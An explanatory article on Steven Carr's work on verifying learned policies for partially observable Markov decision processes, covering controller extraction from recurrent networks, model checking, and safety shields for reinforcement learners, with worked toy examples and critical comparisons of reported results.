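# Steven Carr's research on formal verification and learned policies under partial observability

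## Carr's papers and the problem they address

Steven Carr is a researcher in autonomous systems who, with several co-authors, has developed ways to prove properties of agents that learn to act without seeing the full state of their environment. Examples of such agents are a drone that cannot see round a corner and a rover with only a noisy reading of the rocks around it. The work uses machine learning to find a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent has observed and done so far to a choice of action. It then uses model checking, a family of algorithms that compute whether a mathematical model satisfies a requirement, to prove something about that policy. In the later papers, a computation on the model first determines which actions are provably safe, and the learner may pick only from those.

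Carr studied aerospace engineering and mathematics at the University of Sydney before moving to the University of Texas at Austin. His main collaborators have been Ufuk Topcu, who directs the Autonomous Systems Group at Texas, and Nils Jansen and Sebastian Junges, who were at Radboud University in the Netherlands when they wrote with him. His current position is unclear. The Oden Institute's page on him is titled *Postdoctoral Fellow Center for Autonomy*, but its biography still describes him as a doctoral student, and the Center for Autonomy's *Autonomous Systems Group* page does not list him as a member. The latest firm evidence is a September 2025 paper, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), which gives his affiliation as Texas.

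Most of the research appears in four papers. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network (a neural network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next), extracted a simpler policy from it and checked that policy. They presented the work at IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) appeared at the same conference a year later. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) combined both papers in a long article for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In the fourth paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022)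 studied agents that are still learning and put a filter called a shield between the learner and its environment. The AAAI conference published it in 2023.

A precursor, *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018), used a person to do the job that a neural network would do a year later.

### An agent that cannot see everything

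All of these papers use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, as their model. A POMDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a set of observations. Its transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a rule determines what the agent observes in each state. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Choosing actions is difficult because the agent receives only observations and cannot observe the state directly.

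Carr's usual test case is a grid. A small example has five by five cells, with an agent, a single obstacle that moves at random, and a goal in one corner. A state is a pair of positions, the agent's and the obstacle's, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 states. The agent has four actions, one for each direction. It perceives only whether each of the eight cells around it is blocked, by the obstacle or by the edge of the grid, which allows at most 2⁸ = 256 observations. If none of the eight is blocked, the agent could be in any of the nine cells that do not touch the edge, and for each of these the obstacle could be in any of 16 cells out of view, so 9 × 16 = 144 states produce the same observation.

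A *belief* is the agent's answer to this: a probability for each state, given everything observed and done so far. If the agent starts with no other information, it can give each of the 144 states a probability of 1/144. Then it steps left and finds all three cells on its left blocked. One obstacle cannot block three cells, so this is the edge, and only three positions for the agent itself remain. In general, after action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b:

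b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′. The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in. Since a belief is a list of real numbers, a POMDP with a handful of states can still have infinitely many beliefs, and most of the trouble in this field starts there.

A policy may use the whole history of observations and actions, and it may randomise, so its output is a probability distribution over actions. (The 2018 and 2019 papers call a policy a "strategy".) A *memoryless* policy uses only the current observation. A *finite-state controller* is between these two extremes and has a fixed number of memory nodes. It has one table that gives a distribution over actions for each pair of memory node and observation, and another that gives the next memory node.

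Carr and colleagues use a five-state POMDP to show that a little memory can make a large difference. The agent starts in one of three states, each with probability 1/3, and all three produce the observation "blue". It must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node that always chooses "up" reaches the target with probability 1/3. With a second node, the agent can go up, remember having done so and then go down, which meets the requirement.

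Randomisation can replace some of this memory. In an example from the 2018 paper, a memoryless policy that always goes up reaches the target with probability 2/3. One that goes up with probability p, where 0 < p < 1, reaches it with probability 2/3 + p/3. This probability can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it, whereas a policy with memory reaches the target with probability 1.

The requirement is called the *specification*, and Carr and his co-authors write it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and" and "not", it has operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". For the grid, "do not touch an obstacle until you reach the goal" becomes ¬X U G, where X marks a collision, G marks the goal and U means "until". Adding a probability threshold gives the full specification, P≥0.9(¬X U G). The logic can also express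 tasks that never end, such as going back and forth between two places. Other specifications bound an expected cost, for example by requiring that the agent need at most ten steps on average.

Reinforcement learning instead aims to increase an agent's expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, so nobody has to write down the transition probabilities. But the agent normally learns that an action is disastrous by taking it, and a high average reward doesn't prove that the probability of disaster is below a given bound.

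### Finding a policy is hard, checking one is easy

Policies are learned because, in general, no algorithm can compute the best one directly. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that no procedure can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They proved analogous results for POMDPs with an infinite horizon, where the number of steps has no limit. An optimal choice may depend on the entire history, which grows without end.

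Restricting the problem makes it solvable in principle and still very expensive. Carr and colleagues collect the known results in their 2019 paper:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find an optimal policy, unbounded horizon | undecidable |
| Find a limited-memory policy for a temporal-logic specification | EXPTIME-complete |
| Find an optimal policy, finite horizon and limited memory | PSPACE-complete |
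| Find an optimal memoryless policy | NP-hard |
| Check a fixed finite-memory policy | polynomial time |

EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problems in the two rows below that one. The research exploits the case in the last row.

Checking takes so much less computation because a fixed policy leaves no choices to make. The POMDP gives the probabilities of what happens after each action, and the policy gives the probabilities of the actions. Together they define a purely random process, the *induced Markov chain*. For a memoryless policy π, the probability of moving from s to s′ in this chain is the sum over all actions a of π(a | observation in s) · P(s′ | s, a). The construction is the same for a finite-state controller, except that each state of the chain pairs a state of the world with a memory node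 of the controller. Checking needs no beliefs because it uses the state directly, even though the agent still cannot see it.

A small invented example shows the whole calculation. A corridor has two cells, A and B, that look identical to the agent, with a goal G beyond B and a pit X running alongside. The agent starts in A. The action "right" moves it one cell on with probability 0.9 and drops it into the pit with probability 0.1. The action "left" is safe: from B it leads back to A, and in A the agent bumps into a wall and stays put. Since the cells look the same, a memoryless policy must treat them the same. Let it choose "right" with probability 0.8 and "left" with probability 0.2. The induced chain has four states:

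- From A: to B with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, into the pit with 0.08, back to A with 0.2.
- From B: to G with probability 0.72, into the pit with 0.08, back to A with 0.2.
- G and X: the process ends there.

Write x_A for the probability of ever reaching the goal from A, and x_B for the same from B. At the goal this probability is 1 and in the pit it is 0, so

x_A = 0.2 x_A + 0.72 x_B

x_B = 0.2 x_A + 0.72

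Substituting the first equation, x_A = 0.9 x_B, into the second gives x_B = 0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.878, so x_A ≈ 0.790. These values are exact apart from rounding, because the equations account for all of the infinitely many paths, however many times each loops back to A.

If the specification requires a probability of at least 0.8, this policy falls just short and the model checker rejects it. Because the checker has computed a value for every state, it can also identify the critical states and decisions behind the failure, which together form a *counterexample*. Here the problem is the 20% chance of turning back at B, which leads to another walk past the pit. A policy that always goes right succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and meets the specification.

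Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve the same kind of equations on a far larger scale, for chains of up to billions of states. The time required is polynomial in the size of the chain, but the chain can be big. The grid with one moving obstacle has 625 states at five by five and 810,000 at thirty by thirty. A complicated specification adds to the computation because the software must first translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress on the task. The size of that automaton can be doubly exponential in the number of basic propositions, although Carr and colleagues note that good heuristics keep it down in practice.

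### The arcade game

Carr first used this gap between finding and checking policies in the 2018 paper, which derived them from a person playing a game. The player steered an agent through randomly generated grids. A map showed the fixed landmarks and the goal, but the player could see moving obstacles only within one cell of the agent. The software counted which action the player chose for each observation, pooled observations that called for similar moves, and turned the counts into a memoryless randomised policy. By a standard statistical bound, this required 1,060 choices, or 265 after pooling. PRISM then checked the Markov chain induced by the policy. If the policy failed, the game returned the player to the critical situations from the counterexample to collect more choices.

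On a four-by-four grid, the probability of reaching the goal without a crash rose from 0.129 to 0.799 in three rounds of this process, then stopped rising. An agent that could see the full state could have reached 1. This upper bound is loose, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge such bounds generally are, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the player, the lack of memory, or the task itself.

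The method scaled to a ten-by-ten grid with 44,794 states, which took about 28 minutes. The POMDP version of PRISM ran out of memory at six by six, and a solver based on sampling beliefs ran out at five by five. The comparison somewhat favors the game-based method, because the other tools were computing near-optimal policies, which is harder. PRISM was also about twenty times faster on the smallest grid. When Carr and his co-authors replaced the player with a recurrent network, they kept the loop of proposing a policy, checking it and collecting more data where it failed.

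### Sound but incomplete

Two words from logic describe what such a loop can promise. A method is *sound* if whatever it certifies is true of the model. It is *complete* if it always finds a satisfying policy when one exists. The loop of training, extraction and checking is sound, because a policy gets its certificate only from the model checker, and it makes no difference how the policy came about. A bored game player or a badly trained network can waste everybody's time but cannot produce a false certificate. (The certificate belongs to the controller that the checker examined, and does not carry over to the network behind it.)

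The loop is not complete, and the 1999 result rules out any general method that always stops with the right answer, so failure is hard to interpret. In the corridor, it is easy to see that no policy can succeed with probability 0.9, because every route to the goal includes two risky steps. In a POMDP with a million states, ten failed rounds of training might mean that no good policy exists, or that an eleventh round would have found one. Some narrower questions are decidable. One is whether a policy can reach its goal with probability exactly one while never entering a bad state. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, and the shielding work relies on its decidability.

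Soundness also has a limit that more computing cannot remove. As Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a survey that Carr and Topcu co-wrote, "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". In the model of the corridor, the policy of always going right provably succeeds with probability 0.81. If the real floor is slightly more slippery and the pit catches the agent 15% of the time instead of 10%, the true probability is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The robot then misses its specification even though the proof is still correct.

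## Extracting a controller from a recurrent network and verifying it

From 2019 on, a recurrent network replaced the game player as the source of policies. The iterative method starts with a POMDP whose transition probabilities are all known. Software solves an easier version in which the agent sees the full state, and records the agent's behavior. The network learns to imitate this behavior, and an extraction step turns the network into a small finite-state controller. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the controller meets the specification. If the probability is too low, the counterexample helps to decide whether the network needs more training or the controller needs more memory.

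### Learning from an agent that sees everything

Finding an optimal policy is routine even for millions of states when the states are fully observable. Carr and colleagues therefore ignore the limits on observation at first and use the model checker Storm to compute a policy for the fully observable problem. They then simulate this policy and record each run as a sequence of observations and actions, leaving out the states. In their five-state example, where all three starting states look blue, the recorded runs are "blue, up, blue, down, target", "blue, down, target" and "blue, up, target".

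The network learns to predict the next action in such sequences through supervised learning, without rewards or trial and error. After the first "blue", two of the three runs continue with "up" and one with "down", so the trained network chooses "up" with probability 0.67 and "down" with probability 0.33. After "blue, up, blue" it always chooses "down", the only continuation in the data.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the size of the grid. A five-by-five grid with a moving obstacle took about 4,500 samples, and a ten-by-ten grid took about 100,000. For grids of twenty by twenty and up, Carr and colleagues recorded the runs on a ten-by-ten grid instead. This works because the agent perceives only the eight cells around it, so its observations and actions are the same on a grid of any size.

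Imitating a fully sighted agent works poorly when a task requires gathering information, because such an agent never needs to. In the benchmark RockSample, a simulated Mars rover earns rewards for drilling good rocks and can "check" a rock to get a noisy reading of its quality. An agent that already knows which rocks are good never checks any, so the action is missing from the recordings. Carr and colleagues reported in 2019 that their method did poorly on RockSample compared with SolvePOMDP, a conventional solver. To get results in the 2021 experiments, they made the agent check the closest rock from time to time, a fix they call far from optimal. On a five-by-five grid with five rocks, the automatically extracted controller earned 15.00 and the solver earned 19.23, while a rover that drives straight to the exit without drilling earns 10.

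### From the network to a controller

A recurrent network's memory is a list of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Methods that verify networks directly scale badly and mostly cannot handle this kind of memory, so Carr and his co-authors extract a controller with finitely many memory states from the network and verify that instead.

In 2019, Carr and colleagues designed the controller's memory by hand. One of their rules moves the controller to its next memory node whenever an observation repeats. The network supplied only a distribution over actions for each pair of observation and memory node. This works if somebody knows in advance what is worth remembering.

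*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* took the memory from the network itself, using a quantized bottleneck, a technique that Koul, Fern and Greydanus had published in 2019. An extra component just before the network's output layer compresses the memory into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This gives at most 3^B possible codes, or 27 when B = 3, though many may never come up.

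The software then runs the modified network in simulation. At each step it records the current code, the action, the next observation and the next code. Every code that occurs becomes a memory node, and the records form the table of memory updates. The network's output layer gives the action probabilities for each node and observation.

Controllers with a fixed, hand-designed memory did slightly better than extracted ones on small problems but much worse on larger ones. The smallest maze needs only two memory nodes, the number the designers had chosen, and their controller reached the goal in 4.31 steps on average, against 4.33 for the extracted one. In a longer maze, the hand-designed controller took 100.2 steps and the extracted one 23.0. On a 25-by-25 grid, they took 531 and 35. In most of the 2021 benchmarks, adding memory nodes stopped improving performance much beyond six to eight nodes.

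Rounding the memory changes how the policy behaves, sometimes for the worse, so the guarantee applies only if the robot runs the extracted controller rather than the network.

### More data or more memory?

Suppose that the controller fails the check. The counterexample consists of critical pairs of memory node and state, those from which the prospects are too poor. The software looks at how decisively the controller acts there. The measure is entropy,

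H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) · log μ(a)

where μ(a) is the probability of action a and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. Entropy is 0 if the controller always picks the same action and 1 if it picks all actions equally often. The software averages this over the critical pairs and compares the result with a threshold.

Carr and colleagues reason that high entropy means the network is probably guessing in situations that its training did not cover, so it needs more data. If the entropy is low, the network has made up its mind, and the controller may be too coarse to reproduce its decisions. In that case they add memory. (One passage of the 2020 paper gives this rule in reverse, but its worked example and the 2021 article agree on the version here.)

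In the five-state example, the one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target only from the starting state s₂, so its probability of success is 1/3 instead of the required 0.9. The critical pairs are the single memory node combined with each of the other two starting states, s₀ and s₁. Since the controller always goes up, its entropy is

−1 · log₂ 1 − 0 · log₂ 0 = 0

taking 0 · log 0 as 0. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the software adds a node, and the resulting two-node controller meets the specification.

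The network's learned 0.67/0.33 choice has an entropy of about 0.92, well above the threshold, so the rule would trigger more data collection. But the split arises because the recordings come from an agent that knew which blue state it was in, not because there is too little data. More recordings of the same agent would show the same split, so retraining can help only if the new data is different.

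Carr and colleagues change it with a small linear program. For each observation, they look for a single distribution over actions that makes the worst case as good as possible across all the states that produce this observation. Here is an invented example. Two states look the same. In the first, going left leads to a success probability of 0.9 and going right to 0.3. In the second, left leads to 0.4 and right to 0.8. A fully sighted agent goes left in the first state and right in the second, which is useless advice to an agent that cannot tell them apart. If the agent goes left with probability q, its chances are

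- first state: 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q
- second state: 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.4q

The smaller of the two is largest at q = 0.5, where both are 0.6. The software records new runs that start in critical states and follow the adjusted policy, and the network trains on those.

This improvement is only local, because the linear program treats the success probabilities of the next states as fixed. The example also shows a weakness of the entropy test. An even split has the maximum entropy of 1, so the test would keep indicating that more data is needed, even though no other choice based on this observation alone has a better worst case.

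On the five-by-five grid, the number of critical states fell and the probability of success rose over successive rounds of retraining. Entropy also fell as the network trained on more data. With little data, controllers with more memory nodes tended to act more arbitrarily than smaller ones, which is a good reason not to add memory by default. Policies rarely improved much after eight rounds, and Carr and colleagues stopped at ten.

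### Keeping track of the task

Some specifications require memory for two purposes. An agent that has to go back and forth between two places without hitting an obstacle must work out where it is and remember which place comes next. A network trained on plain recordings has to learn both at once.

In 2021, Carr and colleagues combined the POMDP with the automaton that tracks progress on the task. Each state of the combined model pairs a state of the world with a state of the automaton. The policy that produces the recordings, which sees the full state, can therefore act according to the stage of the task. Counterexamples also become more specific, because they show both where and at what stage of the task the policy fails.

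The gains were modest. On a slippery four-by-four grid, where the agent slides to each side with probability 0.1, the probability of success rose from 0.80 to 0.85. It rose from 0.89 to 0.91 on the five-by-five grid and stayed at 0.98 on the ten-by-ten grid. Computing time on the slippery grids increased by 11% to 132%. For "avoid obstacles until you reach the goal", the product barely changed the results, because this task has no intermediate stages to remember.

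### How good are the controllers?

The main comparison is with PRISM-POMDP, the version of PRISM for partially observable problems, which approximates the best possible policy. Each cell below gives the probability of success and the computing time in the 2021 experiments, using extraction without the automaton. Both methods had 12 GB of memory and at most 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Problem | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller |
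|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle, 4 × 4 | 0.93 in 1,035 s | 0.92 in 160 s |
| Moving obstacle, 5 × 5 | out of memory | 0.95 in 312 s |
| Moving obstacle, 10 × 10 | out of memory | 0.85 in 2,561 s |
| Moving obstacle, 20 × 20 | out of memory | 0.98 in 8,173 s |
| Moving obstacle, 30 × 30 | out of memory | 0.97 in 61,350 s |
| Moving obstacle, 40 × 40 | out of memory | out of time |
| Slippery floor, 4 × 4 | 0.90 in 5 s | 0.80 in 180 s |

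Extraction clearly scales further than PRISM-POMDP. Carr and colleagues list the thirty-by-thirty grid at about 4 million states. They do not explain why this is five times the 810,000 that the positions of agent and obstacle would give, but either count is more than three thousand times that of the biggest navigation grid PRISM-POMDP solved. Extraction compares less well on small problems. On the slippery four-by-four grid, PRISM-POMDP found a much better policy and was 35 times faster.

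On the five-by-five grid, verification took 2.2 seconds, or 0.7% of the total time, while training took two thirds. The share spent on verification grows with the grid, and on the forty-by-forty grid the loop ran out of time mainly because the induced Markov chain took so long to build and check.

A verified probability of 0.95 means that one run in twenty fails on average, even if the model is perfect. Where PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory, nobody knows how much better another policy could have done.

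*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) makes the stronger claim that its policies are "within 2% of the optimum", but this holds for only four of the seven problems with a reference value from a conventional solver. In a maze with seven rows, the extracted controller needed 13.29 steps and SolvePOMDP's policy 12.04, a gap of 10%. On the five-by-five version of the Grid benchmark, the figures were 5.91 and 5.42, a gap of 9%. The claim and the numbers are the same in the preprint and the published version. The 2021 article repeats the claim for its temporal-logic problems, although the gap on the slippery four-by-four grid is 11%. The ten-by-ten navigation result also changes without explanation, from 0.90 in the 2020 paper to 0.85 in the 2021 article, while the computing time is identical to the hundredth of a second.

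None of this affects soundness, but it does mean that "verified" is not the same as "nearly optimal".

### Reinforcement learning and uncertain models

The design of the loop imposes two restrictions. The network learns from an agent that observes more than the network can, and the guarantee depends on exact transition probabilities. (The shields that Carr and colleagues developed later need only a partial model without the probabilities.) More recent work also learns a policy and then checks it. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues use learning to combine sampling with model checking in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026). Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, including Carr's regular co-author Nils Jansen, address both restrictions directly in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

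Their system, Lexpop, trains the recurrent network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator of the POMDP. The network has to succeed with the agent's real observations, so it can learn to gather information when that helps. Lexpop then treats the trained network as a black box, records its behaviour and fits a controller to the recordings. One method merges histories if the network's behaviour after them is statistically indistinguishable. The other trains a second network whose memory is always one of a fixed number of nodes. The user sets that number directly, which avoids the growth of 3^B codes, and the memory updates can be random.

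Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with Saynt, a leading solver that works from the model, on seven problems of up to 520,000 states. They gave Saynt 30 minutes, about as long as Lexpop took. On the largest problem, which involves a drone, the network reached its goal with an estimated probability of 0.61. The extracted controllers had a verified value of 0.58, against 0.40 for Saynt's, and averaged three to five memory nodes. Lexpop did better than Saynt on five of the seven problems. It did clearly worse on rocks-16, where Saynt scored −36.91 and the better of Lexpop's two extraction methods scored −48.70. Most of that gap was present before extraction, since the network itself scored −48.17. Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr's 2021 method to run, so how Lexpop compares with it is unknown.

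To handle uncertainty about the model, Lexpop replaces the single POMDP with a finite family of POMDPs that share states, actions and observations but differ in transition probabilities and rewards. A controller's *robust value* is its value on the member where it performs worst. After each round of training and extraction, a verification tool finds this member for the current controller, and Lexpop adds it to the training set. Picking members at random instead made training unstable and the controllers much less robust.

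On a family of 3,200 drone models, the extracted controllers had a robust value of 0.59, while those of rfPG, the best earlier method, had 0.01. The comparison somewhat favors the extracted controllers, because rfPG needed so much computation on this problem that Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to a single memory node. rfPG did better on the two families with the smallest state spaces.

Extraction loses more performance when one controller has to work across many models. In a family of obstacle-avoidance problems, the performance gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues repeated the extraction without limiting the memory to a finite number of nodes, so the loss came from the same finite memory that makes exact verification possible.

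Using a family of models widens the guarantee, but the guarantee still depends on those models. If a family contains both versions of the corridor, with the pit catching the agent 10% or 15% of the time, the policy of always going right has a robust value of about 0.72. On a floor where the pit catches the agent 20% of the time, the agent would succeed only 64% of the time, and the proof would not cover that case.

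## Shielding a reinforcement learner under partial observability

A certificate for an extracted controller is produced after training, so it doesn't cover what the network did while learning. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a robot that learns by trial and error on a real floor can drive into a pit long before there is a policy to check. Carr and colleagues designed the shield in their AAAI 2023 paper to prevent this. At every step, the shield works out which states the agent could be in and shows the learner only the actions that are safe in all of them.

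### Tracking where the agent could be

Unlike extraction, a shield works without the transition probabilities. The software therefore cannot compute a belief and tracks only the *belief support*, the set of states the agent could be in. If the support is B, and the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0}

In words, B′ contains every state that the agent could have moved to and in which it could have observed z.

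Here is an invented example, a grid with a trap and a goal:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | goal |

The floor is slippery. Each move takes the agent one cell with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1, unless a wall stops it. The agent notices when it is in the trap or at the goal, but the six numbered cells all look the same. It starts in cell 1, goes right and sees an ordinary cell, so the support is now {2, 3}. It has four options:

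- Right: from cell 2 the agent gets to cell 3 or slips into the trap, and from cell 3 it always ends up in the trap.
- Down: the support becomes {5, 6}. Going right from there leads to the goal or to cell 6, and going right from cell 6 leads to the goal.
- Left: the support becomes {1, 2}, and the agent can still go down afterwards.
- Up: the agent bumps into the wall, and the support stays {2, 3}.

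The shield blocks "right" and allows the other three. Its rule comes from a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to enter the trap with probability zero and reach the goal with probability one. A support is *winning* if some policy satisfies this specification starting from it, and a set of winning supports is a *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if the next support will be in the winning region whatever the agent observes.

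Going right from {2, 3} ends in the trap with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. If the agent slipped only once in a thousand moves, the probability would be about 0.002. Neither number is zero, so the shield blocks the action in both cases. The exact probabilities don't matter for reaching the goal either, because an agent that can keep trying, with some fixed chance of success each time, eventually succeeds with probability one. So if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) based their method of computing shields on this fact in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*.

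The drawback is that the shield cannot allow a small risk for the sake of a large benefit. In the corridor example, where every step to the right has a 10% chance of ending in the pit, no policy satisfies the specification from either cell, so this kind of shield does not help.

The shield also does not push the agent towards the goal. In the grid above, the agent could bump into the upper wall forever without taking a blocked action. To guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, Carr and colleagues require a *fair* policy, which takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. A learner that gives every allowed action a positive probability is fair, and Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair. Even with a fair policy, there is no upper limit on how many steps the agent needs. A finished policy that always picks its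 top-rated action is generally not fair, so the theorem guarantees only that it avoids the bad states.

### Computing the winning region

The number of supports can be enormous. The six-by-six version of Obstacle, a benchmark much like the grid above, has 37 states but about 1.1 billion supports. When Junges and colleagues gave a conventional model checker the full set of supports, it ran out of time or memory on nine of twelve problems.

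Their faster method uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a list of constraints. One variable for each observation and action records whether the policy may take that action after that observation. Another for each state records whether the agent may get there. The constraints are roughly these:

- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
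- If the agent may be in a state, it may also be in every state to which the policy's actions can lead from there.
- The agent is never in a bad state.
- Every state the agent may be in has a number, its rank, and at least one possible next state has a lower rank. Only goal states can end this chain, so there is always a path to the goal.

A solution is a memoryless policy that wins from all the states it covers, but often no such policy exists. In an example from the paper, three cells of a maze look the same, with the goal south of the middle one and bad cells south of the other two. The agent has to go south from the middle cell and north from the others, which a memoryless policy cannot do. Once the algorithm has found a winning policy for some supports, it adds a shortcut by treating a switch to that policy as an extra action that leads straight to the goal. It then searches again, and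 the resulting chain of switches gives the agent memory.

Each round enlarges the winning region, which is sound at every stage, so stopping early makes the shield more cautious but no less safe. For the 37-state Obstacle grid, the algorithm took 68 rounds and two seconds to find about 41 million winning supports, or 4% of all supports. The algorithm can miss winning supports, although Junges and colleagues report that it found the largest possible region on their benchmarks.

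### What the model must contain

A partial model lists which states can follow each state and action. The specification determines how accurate this list must be. Let P be the real transition function and P′ the model's.

- For avoiding bad states, P(s′ | s, a) > 0 must imply P′(s′ | s, a) > 0. Every real transition has to be in the model. Extra ones only make the shield more cautious.
- For also reaching the goal, P(s′ | s, a) > 0 must hold if and only if P′(s′ | s, a) > 0. The model must have exactly the real transitions.

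Extra transitions in the model can void the guarantee of reaching the goal because the only route may depend on them. Suppose a door in the model sometimes opens when the agent pushes it, but the real door is locked. An agent that keeps pushing gets through with probability one in the model, but in the real environment it stays safe and never reaches the goal.

The AAAI paper also states the condition for avoiding bad states in reverse. According to one sentence, it is enough that every transition in the partial model exists in the true POMDP, which would permit a model with real transitions missing. The formal definition, which the theorem uses, requires the opposite and is the correct version. (In the 2025 paper on compositional shields it is the formula that is reversed, while the sentence after it is right.)

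The slippery grid shows why the direction matters. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 and the model omits one transition, the slip from cell 2 into the trap. In the model, moving right therefore leads only to cell 3, from which the agent can go down and then right to the goal. So {3} is a winning support, and the shield allows "right". In the real environment, that move lands the agent in the trap one time in ten.

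Missing transitions can also corrupt the tracking. If the modeler leaves out slipping, an agent that moves right from cell 1 has the support {2}, although it may be in cell 3. The shield then allows a second move right, and the two moves together end in the trap with probability 0.19, a risk the correct shield would have ruled out.

Both theorems assume that the model has the right states and observations. Suppose the agent could be in cell 3 or cell 6, and a camera mistakes cell 3 for cell 6. If the model rules out this error, the software drops cell 3 from the support and allows the agent to go right, into the trap. Approximate tracking carries a similar risk. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) combined this type of shield with a planner that represents its belief as a sample of possible states. They acknowledge that the sample can miss an unsafe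 state and rely on large samples to prevent this.

A neural network that interprets camera images may occasionally confuse almost any two states. If the model includes all of these errors, the guarantee still holds, but observations rule out few states, so the support stays large and few actions are safe from every state in it. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested Carr's shield in such settings and concluded that it is sound but may be too conservative to be usable. Their alternative uses labeled data to estimate how often each error occurs, and allows an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability. Its guarantee covers only a limited number of steps and holds only with high probability over the data, and the version with this guarantee does not scale to their largest models.

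### Results with and without the shield

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid domains. In Obstacle the agent crosses a maze of traps, and in Refuel a rover must reach the far corner without running out of energy. Avoid and Evade add moving robots that the agent must not meet, while in Intercept the agent must catch a robot before that robot leaves the grid. Rocks is a variant of RockSample. The domains have between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took 2 to 167 seconds to compute. They used five standard learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, SAC and REINFORCE.

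The table gives the number of violations for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six domains. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the specification in 63% of episodes during training and 20% afterwards. There were no violations with a shield, as the theorem predicts. This shows that the software works, but because the shields came from correct models of the simulated domains, it is no evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

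Shielded agents also usually learned faster. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield, the same agent cannot crash and reaches the goal after about 47 steps, so the learner receives a reward. In Avoid, the unshielded learner converged on hiding in a corner, which earned −100 on average when +991 was possible.

In Obstacle, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the belief support and even the list of actions that the shield would allow, but it still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observations. In another run, an unshielded DQN agent estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733, because going south was a big advantage from some of the cells where it might have been. It went south twice, hit an obstacle and received a penalty of 1,000.

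In Evade, however, the shield barely improved the reward. It seldom restricted the agent, and the collisions it prevented were rare even without it. In very short episodes of Refuel, the unshielded agent did better. It risked running out of fuel and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent had to go back to recharge and never arrived in time. The unshielded agent's advantage faded as the episodes got longer.

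Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. One reason to remove it is that a policy is easier to verify without a shield, for example by their own extraction method. Sudden removal went badly, presumably because an agent that has never been able to take an unsafe action has not learned to avoid it. For gradual removal, they applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent could make a few mistakes and learn from them. They write in the abstract that the agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". This is too strong even for gradual removal, which left 5 violations in 5,000 episodes. That is a very good result compared with 1,023, but there is no proof that the agent is safe once the shield is gone.

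### Building a shield from parts

Computing a shield gets much harder as the model grows. Sheng and colleagues had already divided a grid of four rooms into four smaller models and computed a winning region for each. In 2025, Carr and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning by splitting the states into groups, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each submodel contains one group and the outside states that the agent can enter directly from it, where the submodel ends. The software can compute the submodels' local shields in parallel. The agent may take only the actions that all the local shields allow.

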